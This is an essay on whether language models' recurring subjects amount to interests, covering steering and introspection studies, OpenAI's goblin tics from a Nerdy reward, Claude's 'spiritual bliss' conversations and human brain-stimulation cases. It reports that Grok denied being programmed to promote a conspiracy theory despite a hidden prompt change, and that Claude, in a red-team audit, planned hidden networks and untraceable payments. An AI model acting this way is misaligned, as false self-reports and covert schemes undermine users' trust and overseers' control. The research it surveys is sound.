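In other controls, steered models affirmed absurd claims. At a layer and strength where detection worked well, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel that it had hands. It also said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, steered models were about as likely to report an injection in another model, which they knew only from a transcript, as in themselves. At the layers where this was less of a problem, the detection rate exceeded the rates for all these absurd claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think that some of the detection is real.

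The researchers have become less sure what kind of access a model's self-reports involve. In an earlier version of their paper, they took the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence of direct access. They later found that questions about the model itself also got low rates when the prompt was as long as the one about the other model. Some of the gap remained with a shorter prompt about another model, but they are no longer confident that it shows direct access.

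As one control, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether it had a special interest in fruits. Without steering, it answered no. When they injected ten concepts, including "editor", "statement" and "winner", at various layers and strengths, it said yes 22.7% of the time, though none of the concepts was a fruit. They connect this to Qwen's habit of guessing "apple". If steering towards "editor" can make a model claim an interest in fruit, a steered model's claim to be interested in something is very weak evidence even of which subject the steering favours.

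### Why a denial may be only a habit

Macar and colleagues used 500 concepts to trace how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injections. (Lindsey is one of the researchers, so this study is not fully independent of his.) They found that certain features in the later layers, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "No" when no concept has been injected. An injected concept activates many different features in earlier layers, and these weaken the gates. When the researchers reset the leading gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

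The model named the concept mostly through mechanisms in later layers, separate from those that detected the injection. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's result that a model can detect an injection and still name the wrong concept.

The tendency to answer no comes partly from training. Before its final training, Gemma claimed to detect injected thoughts about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which is available at several stages of training, false claims dropped to nearly zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training also gave the model some ability to tell real injections from controls.

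But training may also hide a model's ability to detect steering. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests, so they removed a direction in Gemma's activity that produces refusals. At a fairly low injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when their models said they detected nothing, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as in control trials. Later layers then suppressed this signal.

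These results allow another reading of Golden Gate Claude's statement that, as an artificial intelligence, it had no particular obsession with the bridge. A model could learn to give that sort of answer to any question about its mental life, whether or not one of its features was clamped. If Claude 3 Sonnet had a similar habit, its denial would be evidence about its training, but would reveal little about the bridge feature.

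We can't fix this by training models to stop denying things. Lindsey also tested versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, and some of them often reported injected thoughts when there were none. If a model says yes too easily, we learn no more about it from its answers than we would if it always said no.

### A model that a prompt tells to be obsessed

A model's report of an injected thought might not even show that somebody changed its activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a third kind of trial to Lindsey's test. In these trials they left the activity alone and put text before the question, such as "You are obsessed with X", followed by a claim that everything the model wants to say relates to X.

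Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both passed the original test, with few false positives and a fair number of detections. They also frequently labelled the trials with the obsession text as injected thoughts, which could be a reasonable mistake when the only other option is that nothing happened. But when Singh and colleagues added the option of reporting a manipulated text, the models still failed to distinguish it from an injected thought. Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

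Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may just be responding to anything unusual. They want evidence of second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations. They say a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large would not count. They do not claim to have shown that models can't introspect, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

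*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. On Lindsey's criteria, detecting a change inside oneself counts if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't merely translate the change into an answer. This part of the dispute is mostly about how strictly to define "introspection". Singh and colleagues' result matters on either definition to somebody who wants to know why a model keeps talking about bridges. If an instruction to be obsessed can produce the same report as steering, we can't tell from the report which one happened.

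Researchers also dispute whether steering simply makes models more likely to answer yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that it does in small models, where steering affected answers to questions such as whether the moon is made of green cheese, as well as to the question about injected thoughts. The same paper acknowledges that the problem may not arise in models as large as Claude Opus 4. This would fit the results of Lindsey's controls, and Lederman and Mahowald found only isolated exceptions on plain factual questions. A bias towards "yes" also does not account for some small-model results. Macar and colleagues cite Godet's work on Mistral-22B. That model showed the same shift towards "yes" on control questions but could still detect injections better than chance in a test without yes-or-no answers.

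### Teaching a model to notice steering

Training can make models much better at detecting steering. Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa (2026) used light fine-tuning to teach models to do this. Their best model detected steering with 95.5% accuracy and named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in its training, without false positives. The training also made the model worse at refusing requests. Macar and colleagues instead learned a single fixed vector and added it to Gemma's activations, which raised detection on new concepts by about 75 percentage points, again without false positives. They think the vector mainly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects.

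Macar and colleagues describe a study by Pearson-Vogel and others in which giving a Qwen model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. The low rates in earlier tests may therefore be partly due to how the researchers asked. Lindsey's tests on Claude also predate the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best, but among the others success did not closely follow capability, so it is hard to predict how newer models would do.

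A version of Golden Gate Claude with this kind of training might have answered the user's question by saying that somebody was steering it towards the bridge, but it might still have kept talking about the bridge. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* reports Rivera and Africa's finding that a model can detect steering without resisting it.

Rivera and Africa could train their models because they knew the right answer on every trial, having either injected the concept themselves or chosen not to. Nobody knows the right answer to whether a model is interested in bridges, so training a model to say that it is, or that it isn't, would produce confident answers that are no better as evidence.

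## Recurring subjects that nobody steered

Language models have kept returning to goblins, cosmic unity and a British cultural theorist without anyone changing their internal activity. A *spontaneous preoccupation* is one that appears without steering or an instruction to raise the subject. These preoccupations look more like interests than Golden Gate Claude's preoccupation with the bridge does, because no researcher chose the subject.

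A spontaneous preoccupation still has a cause. If a woman hums a tune all morning because the supermarket was playing it, we would call her humming spontaneous because nobody asked her to do it. A language model's output depends on its weights, its input and the random draw of each token. Chance won't produce the same subject in thousands of answers, so the cause must lie in the weights or the input.

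Training may have changed the weights by rewarding answers that contained the subject. The input may include an instruction that the user can't see, which makes the preoccupation look spontaneous when it isn't. The input also includes the conversation so far, and earlier mentions of a subject make further ones more likely. These three sources can combine, and the replies alone often don't show which of them are responsible.

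### How goblins got into ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, mostly in metaphors. Mother Jones (2026) collected examples from users, including "sensible little goblin" and "ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI investigated the habit and traced it to the models' training, as described in *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026).

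OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, when it checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include those words. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since GPT-5.1 came out, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

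A rise of 175% means the word became 2.75 times as common. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so we can't tell how often a typical user would have seen it. If the word had appeared in one answer in 100,000 before the rise, it would have appeared in about one in 36,000 afterward. The company did not find the rise especially alarming at the time.

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase, and this time the company found that it was concentrated in conversations using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy added a system prompt with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often in an average Nerdy response as in an average response without that personality.

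OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread the word "goblin" more evenly. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a playful prompt would bring out any fashionable joke more than a question about tax would. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published don't mention creatures, so they can explain why the answers were whimsical but not why so many of them involved goblins.

The better evidence comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

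That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The comparison also doesn't quite show that the word itself raised the scores. An answer that calls an oven a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "rascal" in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions, but it doesn't describe such a test. Whether the word itself raised the scores may not matter much for the trained model, because reinforcement learning can also strengthen a word that only accompanies the rewarded style.

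### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins also rose in answers without the prompt, and by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented figures, if mentions tripled from 20 to 60 per 1,000 answers with the prompt, they would also roughly triple without it, from 0.2 to 0.6. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

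A constant push would also produce equal proportional rises, because adding a fixed amount to a rare word's log-odds multiplies its probability by almost the same factor whatever the starting point. The 175% rise after GPT-5.1 would correspond to a push of about 1, far below the 6 or 8 that made a word conspicuous in the invented bridge example. Training may therefore have acted roughly like weak steering towards goblins in every conversation. This is only an inference from the pattern of the increases, since OpenAI does not report looking for a goblin feature inside the model.

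OpenAI also describes a loop through which later training could strengthen the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model then produces the tic more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning makes the model even more likely to produce the tic.

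If each round made "goblin" one and a half times as common, six rounds would make it about 11 times as common, even though nobody ever decided that the model should talk about goblins. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so the fourth step did happen. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from this loop rather than the original reward.

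The same search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. An interest in goblins would not easily explain this list, since pigeons have little to do with folklore, but "a stubborn little pigeon" works in the same kind of joke.

### The return in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, and it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had first encouraged it.

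OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it does not show whether the changes to training worked in later models.

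OpenAI writes that its employees immediately noticed GPT-5.5's "strange affinity for goblins" when they began testing it in Codex. OpenAI wrote this after it had traced the habit to a reward, so we don't know whether the employees described it as a liking at the time. Even after the cause was known, 9to5Mac, which quotes OpenAI's account, described the model as "unreasonably attached" to goblins and gremlins.

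A small test in the forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later* is more informative than the choice of words. Each of several GPT models was asked ten times what it would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins, with or without the Codex instruction. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned them once without the instruction. Ten answers without a mention can't rule out a true rate of up to about a quarter, but the question was an ideal opportunity for a model interested in goblins to bring them up.

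The result fits a habit of speech. A man who calls every traffic jam a nightmare isn't interested in nightmares and may have nothing to say about them. The model that mentioned filthy little goblins was talking about ovens, whereas Golden Gate Claude talked about the bridge itself.

One example goes beyond metaphor. The Decoder reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked a lot more like a goblin. This is weak evidence, because a badly drawn unicorn may well look like a goblin anyway.

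### Instructions that the user cannot see

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about white people in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got an answer about attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song.

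xAI explained that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. In the statement that Gizmodo quotes, the company said that the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". An xAI employee made it, according to Newsday (2025), and got around the company's review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The explanation comes from xAI alone, but it fits the way the replies stopped within a few hours. The goblins, by contrast, survived the removal of the Nerdy prompt because training had changed the weights.

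Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that when the news channel CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had specifically programmed it to promote the subject, Grok said no. Unless xAI had already reversed the change, the instruction was in the model's input when it answered, so a user can't count on a model to report even a cause that is written in its prompt.

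Hidden instructions can also remove a subject. OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex to stop mentioning goblins, so somebody who used it for a week and saw none could easily assume that the model had lost the tendency. How often a subject comes up therefore shows little about a model's own tendencies unless we know the system prompt.

### Two Claude models with nothing to do

The best-known example of feedback within a conversation comes from 200 open-ended, 30-turn conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reports on them in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model.

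In 90% to 100% of the interactions, the two copies quickly started discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank space that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji, a count Anthropic confirmed in a note.

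Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The company says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated safety tests where Claude had a specific task or role. In one of these interactions, an auditor was trying to get Claude to seek rewards in dangerous ways. Claude began with plans for hidden computer networks and untraceable payments, and ended with short lines of Buddhist verse.

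Conversations with people seem to have gone this way much less often. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between users and an early version of Opus 4 for signs of strong emotion and found extreme happiness or joy in 0.71% of them. About 70 of these (3.87%) were in a cluster about philosophical exploration of consciousness. The screening would have missed calm discussions of consciousness, but it should have caught most of the ecstatic ones.

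When Anthropic let the models end the conversation at any point, they typically did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but stopped before the spiritual language, emoji and silence of the bliss state. Models that wanted to reach that state would have had a reason to keep talking until they got there.

One possible explanation is that people usually thank each other just before they part. If the models can't leave, they still have to write something after the thanks, and further thanks could easily turn into hymns. Bowman describes a similar sequence in *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 magazine interview with him and Fish, who both work at Anthropic and ran experiments of this kind. He says that models reach a natural stopping point in a discussion, become grateful for it and only then drift into bliss. Fish suggests that the models may not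 want to go there and may do so only because the conversation continues, but he does not claim to know which explanation is right.

Anthropic also showed Opus 4 the transcripts and asked it to interpret them. The model claimed wonder and curiosity, and said that if it had any experiences, it would see these as joyous states. It had just read thousands of words about joy, so its answer is weak evidence of why the conversations went that way.

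### Small biases, repeated

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the conversations to a game people play with image generators. They ask the program to copy a picture, then to copy the copy, and so on. The series often ends in a grotesque caricature of a Black person, whoever was in the original picture. Alexander suggests that a bias too slight to notice in one copy builds up over many. Claude could similarly have a slight spiritual bias that each instance picks up from the other and strengthens.

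A small bias is not enough by itself, because the replies also have to preserve what came before. Let s be the strength of a theme at turn n. Suppose each reply keeps a multiple g of the existing strength and adds a small bias b:

sₙ₊₁ = g · sₙ + b

If b is 1 and the theme starts at zero, its strength after 30 turns depends heavily on g:

| g | What each reply does with the theme | Strength after 30 turns |
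|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lets half of it fade | 2 |
| 1 | Preserves it | 30 |
| 1.2 | Exaggerates it by a fifth | About 1,180 |

A person who gets bored and changes the subject lowers g. Two copies of an agreeable model talking to each other are much less likely to do this, which may be why the bliss state was much more common between models than with users.

In the replies to Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, readers disputed his example. Several thought that the image generator makes every picture slightly darker and yellower. One of them repeated the game with a picture of a tree, which turned sepia and finally almost black. If they are right, the caricatures came at least partly from a colour bias that looked like a racial one. The end of a long feedback process may therefore reveal little about the bias that started it. Claude's mysticism could likewise come from a tendency to agree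 warmly, with no particular leaning towards mysticism.

Bowman and Fish accept part of Alexander's explanation. Bowman thinks it is about right, since fine-tuning teaches the models to take conversations in a warm, curious and open-hearted direction, and fifty rounds of that could well end in mantras. Fish is surprised that two copies of a model nearly always end up at this particular extreme, though not that they end up at one. Claude presumably has many slight biases, and he suggests that this one may be subtly stronger than the rest, but he says the causes are still very uncertain.

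One of Alexander's readers answered a similar objection by pointing out that some bias has to be the strongest, and that even if it is only 1.001 times as strong as the next one, it will dominate after enough rounds. But after 30 turns, a theme whose growth factor per turn is 1.001 times its nearest rival's would be only 3% ahead. To be ten times as strong by then, it would need a growth factor about 8% larger than the rival's. If several biases had been almost equal, different conversations should have ended in different places, so either this bias was considerably stronger or the conversations had something else in common.

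They did have the same starting point. Another reader suggested that two AI assistants with no task have little to talk about except being AI assistants, which leads naturally to consciousness. In an example Anthropic published, one model proposes in the first message that they discuss their experiences as AI models. The subject came up before feedback could have had much effect, so feedback explains the later intensity better than it explains the choice of subject.

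It doesn't fully explain the later stages either. Fish points out that if talk about consciousness simply reinforced itself, we would expect the philosophy to keep getting deeper. Instead, the conversations moved from philosophy to speculation, then to something like manic bliss, and finally to calm and silence. The model above can't produce that sequence because it has only one number for one theme.

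Two of the readers ran their own tests. One had two copies of ChatGPT discuss meatballs and found that after about ten messages they had become "meatball evangelists". The other tested a third reader's theory that Claude was following a familiar science-fiction story about how advanced AIs talk to each other. This reader asked a single Claude to write such a conversation, and it produced a discussion of consciousness and empathy, but no mysticism. Each test was run only once, but the meatball conversation suggests that feedback can make models enthusiastic about a subject that somebody else chose.

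Anthropic describes a related test in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A user sent the model only the word "hi", repeatedly. After about seven confused replies, the model typically settled on some form of entertainment, often a serial story, and built on it for 50 to 100 turns. One story had two ducks and a burning candle, another had a golden retriever in a necktie, and a third followed eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia.

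The user contributed almost nothing to these stories, so each grew mainly out of the model's own earlier replies. The characters recurred throughout a conversation but differed between conversations, as we should expect from feedback alone. A subject that also returns in unrelated conversations must have a cause that those conversations share, such as the weights, the system prompt or a similar situation. For example, the stories often touched on loneliness, which might reflect something in the model but is also an obvious theme when somebody keeps saying only "hi".

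### What later Claude models talked about

Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in the same system card, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The opening instruction, which varied in wording, told the models they could act freely. Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50%), while Opus 4.6 most often discussed the performative side of the exchange (46%).

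The most common topic for Mythos Preview, also at 50%, was uncertainty. This differs less from earlier models than the category suggests, because the uncertainty was mostly about the model's own experience. Its typical opening message is a request for an unrehearsed answer about what the other copy's experience is like. A reader could reasonably classify many of the transcripts under consciousness instead.

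The endings changed more clearly. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emoji (66% and 57%), while 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end. These endings all fit the idea that the later turns show what a model does when a conversation has finished but the program keeps prompting it for replies.

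So the bliss state depends on how Anthropic trained particular models, and not every pair of language models falls into it when left alone. Anthropic doesn't say what it changed. Bowman had already warned in 2025 that such comparisons are far from controlled experiments, because the models differ in their training data, how Anthropic trained them on it, and their fine-tuning.

Anthropic writes that the conversations reveal distinct "personalities", but that it is unclear when to treat these as personalities in a meaningful sense and when as trained habits of style. It also noticed that all the models lacked direction when they had no outside goal. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together, but dropped it within a few turns. An interest in consciousness should instead have led them from one question to another.

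### Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel

The Mythos Preview card also has a short passage headed "A fondness for particular philosophers". According to Anthropic, the model brought up Mark Fisher, a British cultural theorist, in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. When asked to say more about him, it gave replies such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher."

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel also recurs. Mythos Preview discussed his 1974 essay "What is it like to be a bat?" when explaining its wish to create an immersive artwork about the senses of other animals. Anthropic's researchers used activation verbalizers, which put a model's internal activity into words, and found references to Nagel in Mythos Preview's activity during discussions of consciousness and experience.

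Nagel is the easier case to explain. His essay is one of the most famous works on consciousness, so a model that has learned from philosophical writing will associate him with the subject. The internal evidence shows *salience*, meaning how readily a concept comes into a model's processing and output. We would find the same activity in a model that knew the literature without wanting anything.

Fisher's recurrence is more puzzling, because a general conversation about philosophy doesn't lead to him as naturally. If the conversations were separate, feedback within each one cannot explain why he kept coming up. That leaves the weights, the prompts or a similarity between the conversations, and Anthropic does not say which. Carrigan (2026), in *Claude Mythos is particularly fond of Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel*, asked whether anybody had offered a plausible explanation. The forum user eye you,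 in *eye you's shortform*, points out that Fisher liked "not x but y" constructions and that Claude used them long before the card mentioned him. eye you wonders whether the similar style might have come first and led to the interest in Fisher. This is speculation, but a resemblance in style could make Fisher's name more probable without any special regard for his ideas.

The model made the remark about hoping for a question after the user had asked it, when an enthusiastic reply was the natural thing to write, so the remark doesn't show that the wish existed beforehand. To support that claim, we would need some sign of the hope earlier in the conversation, such as repeated hints about Fisher while the user was talking about something else.

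Anthropic introduces this whole part of the card as illustrative and warns that the observations may not be robust or hold in other settings, so it would be wrong to attribute a firm interpretation to the company. It also uses "fondness" loosely. A few pages earlier, it lists "a fondness for saying 'wedge'" among Mythos Preview's verbal habits, presumably to describe the model's word choice rather than an interest in wedges.

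A post on longform.social goes further than the card and calls Fisher and Nagel the model's "favorite" philosophers, meaning the ones it appears to bring up most. Anthropic gives no counts for these two or for anyone else, including Kant and Wittgenstein, so we can't tell whether Fisher came up unusually often or whether people remembered him because they hadn't expected him.

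## The argument from steering, premise by premise

Golden Gate Claude talked about the bridge as an enthusiast would, yet there is little sign that it was interested in the bridge. This suggests an argument against reading other models' recurring subjects as interests:

1. Steering alone can make a model show the outward signs of interest in a subject: it returns to the subject unprompted, writes about it warmly and says that it finds it fascinating.
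2. The steered model has no interest in the subject.
3. The case for an interest behind a spontaneous preoccupation rests on the same signs.
4. Therefore, those signs do not establish an interest.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and one steered model is enough to support it, because a single case of the signs without the interest shows that the signs don't prove the interest. The argument leaves open whether any language model has interests. Similarly, a boy who wants to stay home from school can hold a thermometer against a lamp until it reads 39 degrees. His mother learns that a high reading doesn't prove a fever, but she can't conclude that her children never have one.

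Claude had learned how people praise bridges before it was steered, so "steering alone" in the first premise means only that the same weights and prompt produce the signs with the clamp and not without it. An unsteered model has learned the same words of praise, so it too may produce the signs with little more than something to bring up the subject.

### Are the steered signs too crude?

Someone interested in bridges will talk about them on a trip to San Francisco but not in a pretzel recipe, whereas Golden Gate Claude mentioned them even in the recipe. Perhaps steering produces only a crude imitation of the signs of interest, which a careful observer could tell from the real ones.

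Measurements of steering give this objection some support. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as talking like a pirate or being more extraverted, and had a judge model rate the answers out of 100. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, while plain instructions gave 78.6 and 82.4 in the two models that received them. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with instructions. As steering strength increased, the target behaviour grew stronger and then faded, while relevance and coherence only fell. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for six personas, and that standard tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict the loss of coherence.

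The closest imitation of the bridge demonstration had the same trouble. dlouapre tried to make Llama 3.1 8B obsessed with the Eiffel Tower by amplifying a feature whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. Asked for business ideas, it clearly mentioned the tower at 11, but at 8 its answers were at most vaguely inspired by French food and culture. The best single strength was about twice the recorded maximum. At that strength, a judge model scored the answers to 400 prompts 0.78 out of 2 for fluency, compared with 1.55 when a system prompt simply required the tower in every answer.

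But how crude the signs are depends on the strength and method of steering. Two papers suggest this, although neither concerns obsession with a subject. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of logical reasoning, fluency mostly survived at the strengths that worked best, around 0.4 to 0.6 on the paper's scale, and fell significantly only at 0.8 and above. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds guards that keep the steered activity close to its normal size and range. The guards improved the text, which the paper attributes to keeping the activity in its natural range rather than to weaker steering.

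Weak steering can even make a model look selective about when it mentions the bridge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering multiplies the odds of a mention by 20. If an unsteered model mentions the bridge in 5% of its answers about holidays in California, the steered model does so in about 51%. If the unsteered model mentions it in 1 of 10,000 answers about income tax, the steered model does so in about 1 of 500. The steered model would often bring up the bridge when it was relevant and almost never in an answer about tax, as we would expect of a polite enthusiast. Steering multiplies the odds by the same amount in both cases, but a user would notice the effect only where the model was already fairly likely to mention the bridge.

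An observer therefore can't rely on clumsiness to detect steering. Spontaneous preoccupations are sometimes clumsy too, as the filthy goblin ovens and the 2,725 spiral emoji show. Golden Gate Claude shows that steering can produce all three signs in a crude form. The arithmetic and steering on other targets make it plausible that steering can also produce all three at once in a subtle form, but this is an extrapolation. This makes the argument weaker against a preoccupation that comes up only where it is relevant.

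### The patient who came to love Johnny Cash

Even if steering perfectly reproduces the signs of an interest, someone could argue that the steered model had one. Anthropic's researchers caused its fixation on purpose, but an artificial cause doesn't obviously make an interest unreal.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a patient, Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain in December 2006. In deep brain stimulation, such electrodes deliver a continuing series of electrical pulses. His targeted the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Within six months, with the help of behavioural therapy, his disorder went from extremely severe to mild.

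Music had never been very important to Mr. B. For decades he had liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He listened to more of Cash's songs and found that he preferred the performances of the 1970s and 1980s, when Cash's voice was fuller. He bought all of the CDs and DVDs, and for years he played almost nothing else without growing tired of it. When the stimulators ran down or were accidentally turned off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

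Mr. B.'s interest in Johnny Cash seems to have been real. He explored the music, developed preferences within it and spent money on it. Mantione and colleagues considered whether he had exchanged one obsession for another, but rejected the idea because he enjoyed the songs, felt no anxiety before listening and felt no discomfort when something kept him from listening.

If an artificial cause ruled out an interest, the argument from steering would prove too much. No chatbot could have an interest, whatever it did, because a company's training shapes everything about how a chatbot talks. The rule would also cast doubt on much of human taste, which owes a lot to parents, schools and radio stations.

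So the claim that Golden Gate Claude lacked an interest has to rest on what was missing after its fixation began, not on how it began. Mr. B. had a shelf full of records. The model recommended and praised the bridge, but there is no good evidence that it tried to learn about the bridge or gave anything up for it.

The two interventions also acted on different things. The electrode stimulated a region that helps determine what a person finds rewarding, but it carried no information about Johnny Cash, whose music came from the radio. *Brain Connectivity Networks and the Aesthetic Experience of Music* describes an experiment in which people could spend money on clips of unfamiliar songs, and activity in the nucleus accumbens was the main predictor of how much they would pay. The clamp supplied a topic but nothing known to make a topic rewarding. A closer match to the electrode would be to turn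 up the direction that Gilg and colleagues used to control which task a Gemma model chose, then let the model come across a topic by itself.

Mr. B. does weaken one reason for doubting the steered model's interest, that the clamp was constant. His enjoyment of Johnny Cash didn't fade either. An interest can evidently stay constant for years, as long as the person responds to the subject in other ways, as Mr. B. did by having a Cash song for every mood.

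This evidence comes from a single patient, and the off periods were accidents in which he could presumably have known that the stimulation had stopped. Mantione and colleagues also allow for a less direct route. After treatment, Mr. B. felt so much more confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II", and the songs may have suited his new self because they made him feel like the hero of a film. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, warn that even the trials critics have called for may not show whether stimulation directly causes changes in personality. Both routes begin with an electrode, however, so which one is right matters less to the present argument than to neurologists.

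### Vacuum cleaners, paintings and aimless sorting

Medication provides more cases. Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the signalling chemical dopamine, and some of them develop new compulsions. *True vignettes* describes a woman who went to buy a vacuum cleaner and found the machines very interesting. She bought a second one for upstairs, one for her son and a small handheld one. She has stopped buying them but still looks at them whenever she visits the department store. She found the interest bizarre.

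The drugs are probably a cause of such behaviour. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, screened 470 Parkinson's patients and found signs of an impulse control disorder in 15.4% of those on dopamine agonists and 6.9% of the others. Patients who take the same drugs for pituitary tumours also have a higher risk, with about 2.4 times the odds according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders*, so Parkinson's disease can't be the whole explanation. These studies are observational. The behaviour also reveals little about its cause in any one patient, since about 15 of the roughly 54 patients who screened positive in the study by Binck and colleagues were not taking the drugs.

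Dopamine drugs can also cause fixation with much less sign of an interest. In a condition called punding, a patient may spend hours sorting objects, or taking them apart and reassembling them, for no purpose. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* reports that reward and pleasure are not the main motives, and that patients often find the activity unrewarding yet become anxious or annoyed when interrupted. The subject of the fixation is seldom random, and eight of the ten patients described in *Patterns of Neuropsychological Profile and Cortical Thinning in Parkinson’s Disease with Punding* had one closely related to a former job or hobby. Clamping a feature doesn't depend on any such history, since Anthropic's researchers could pick any feature.

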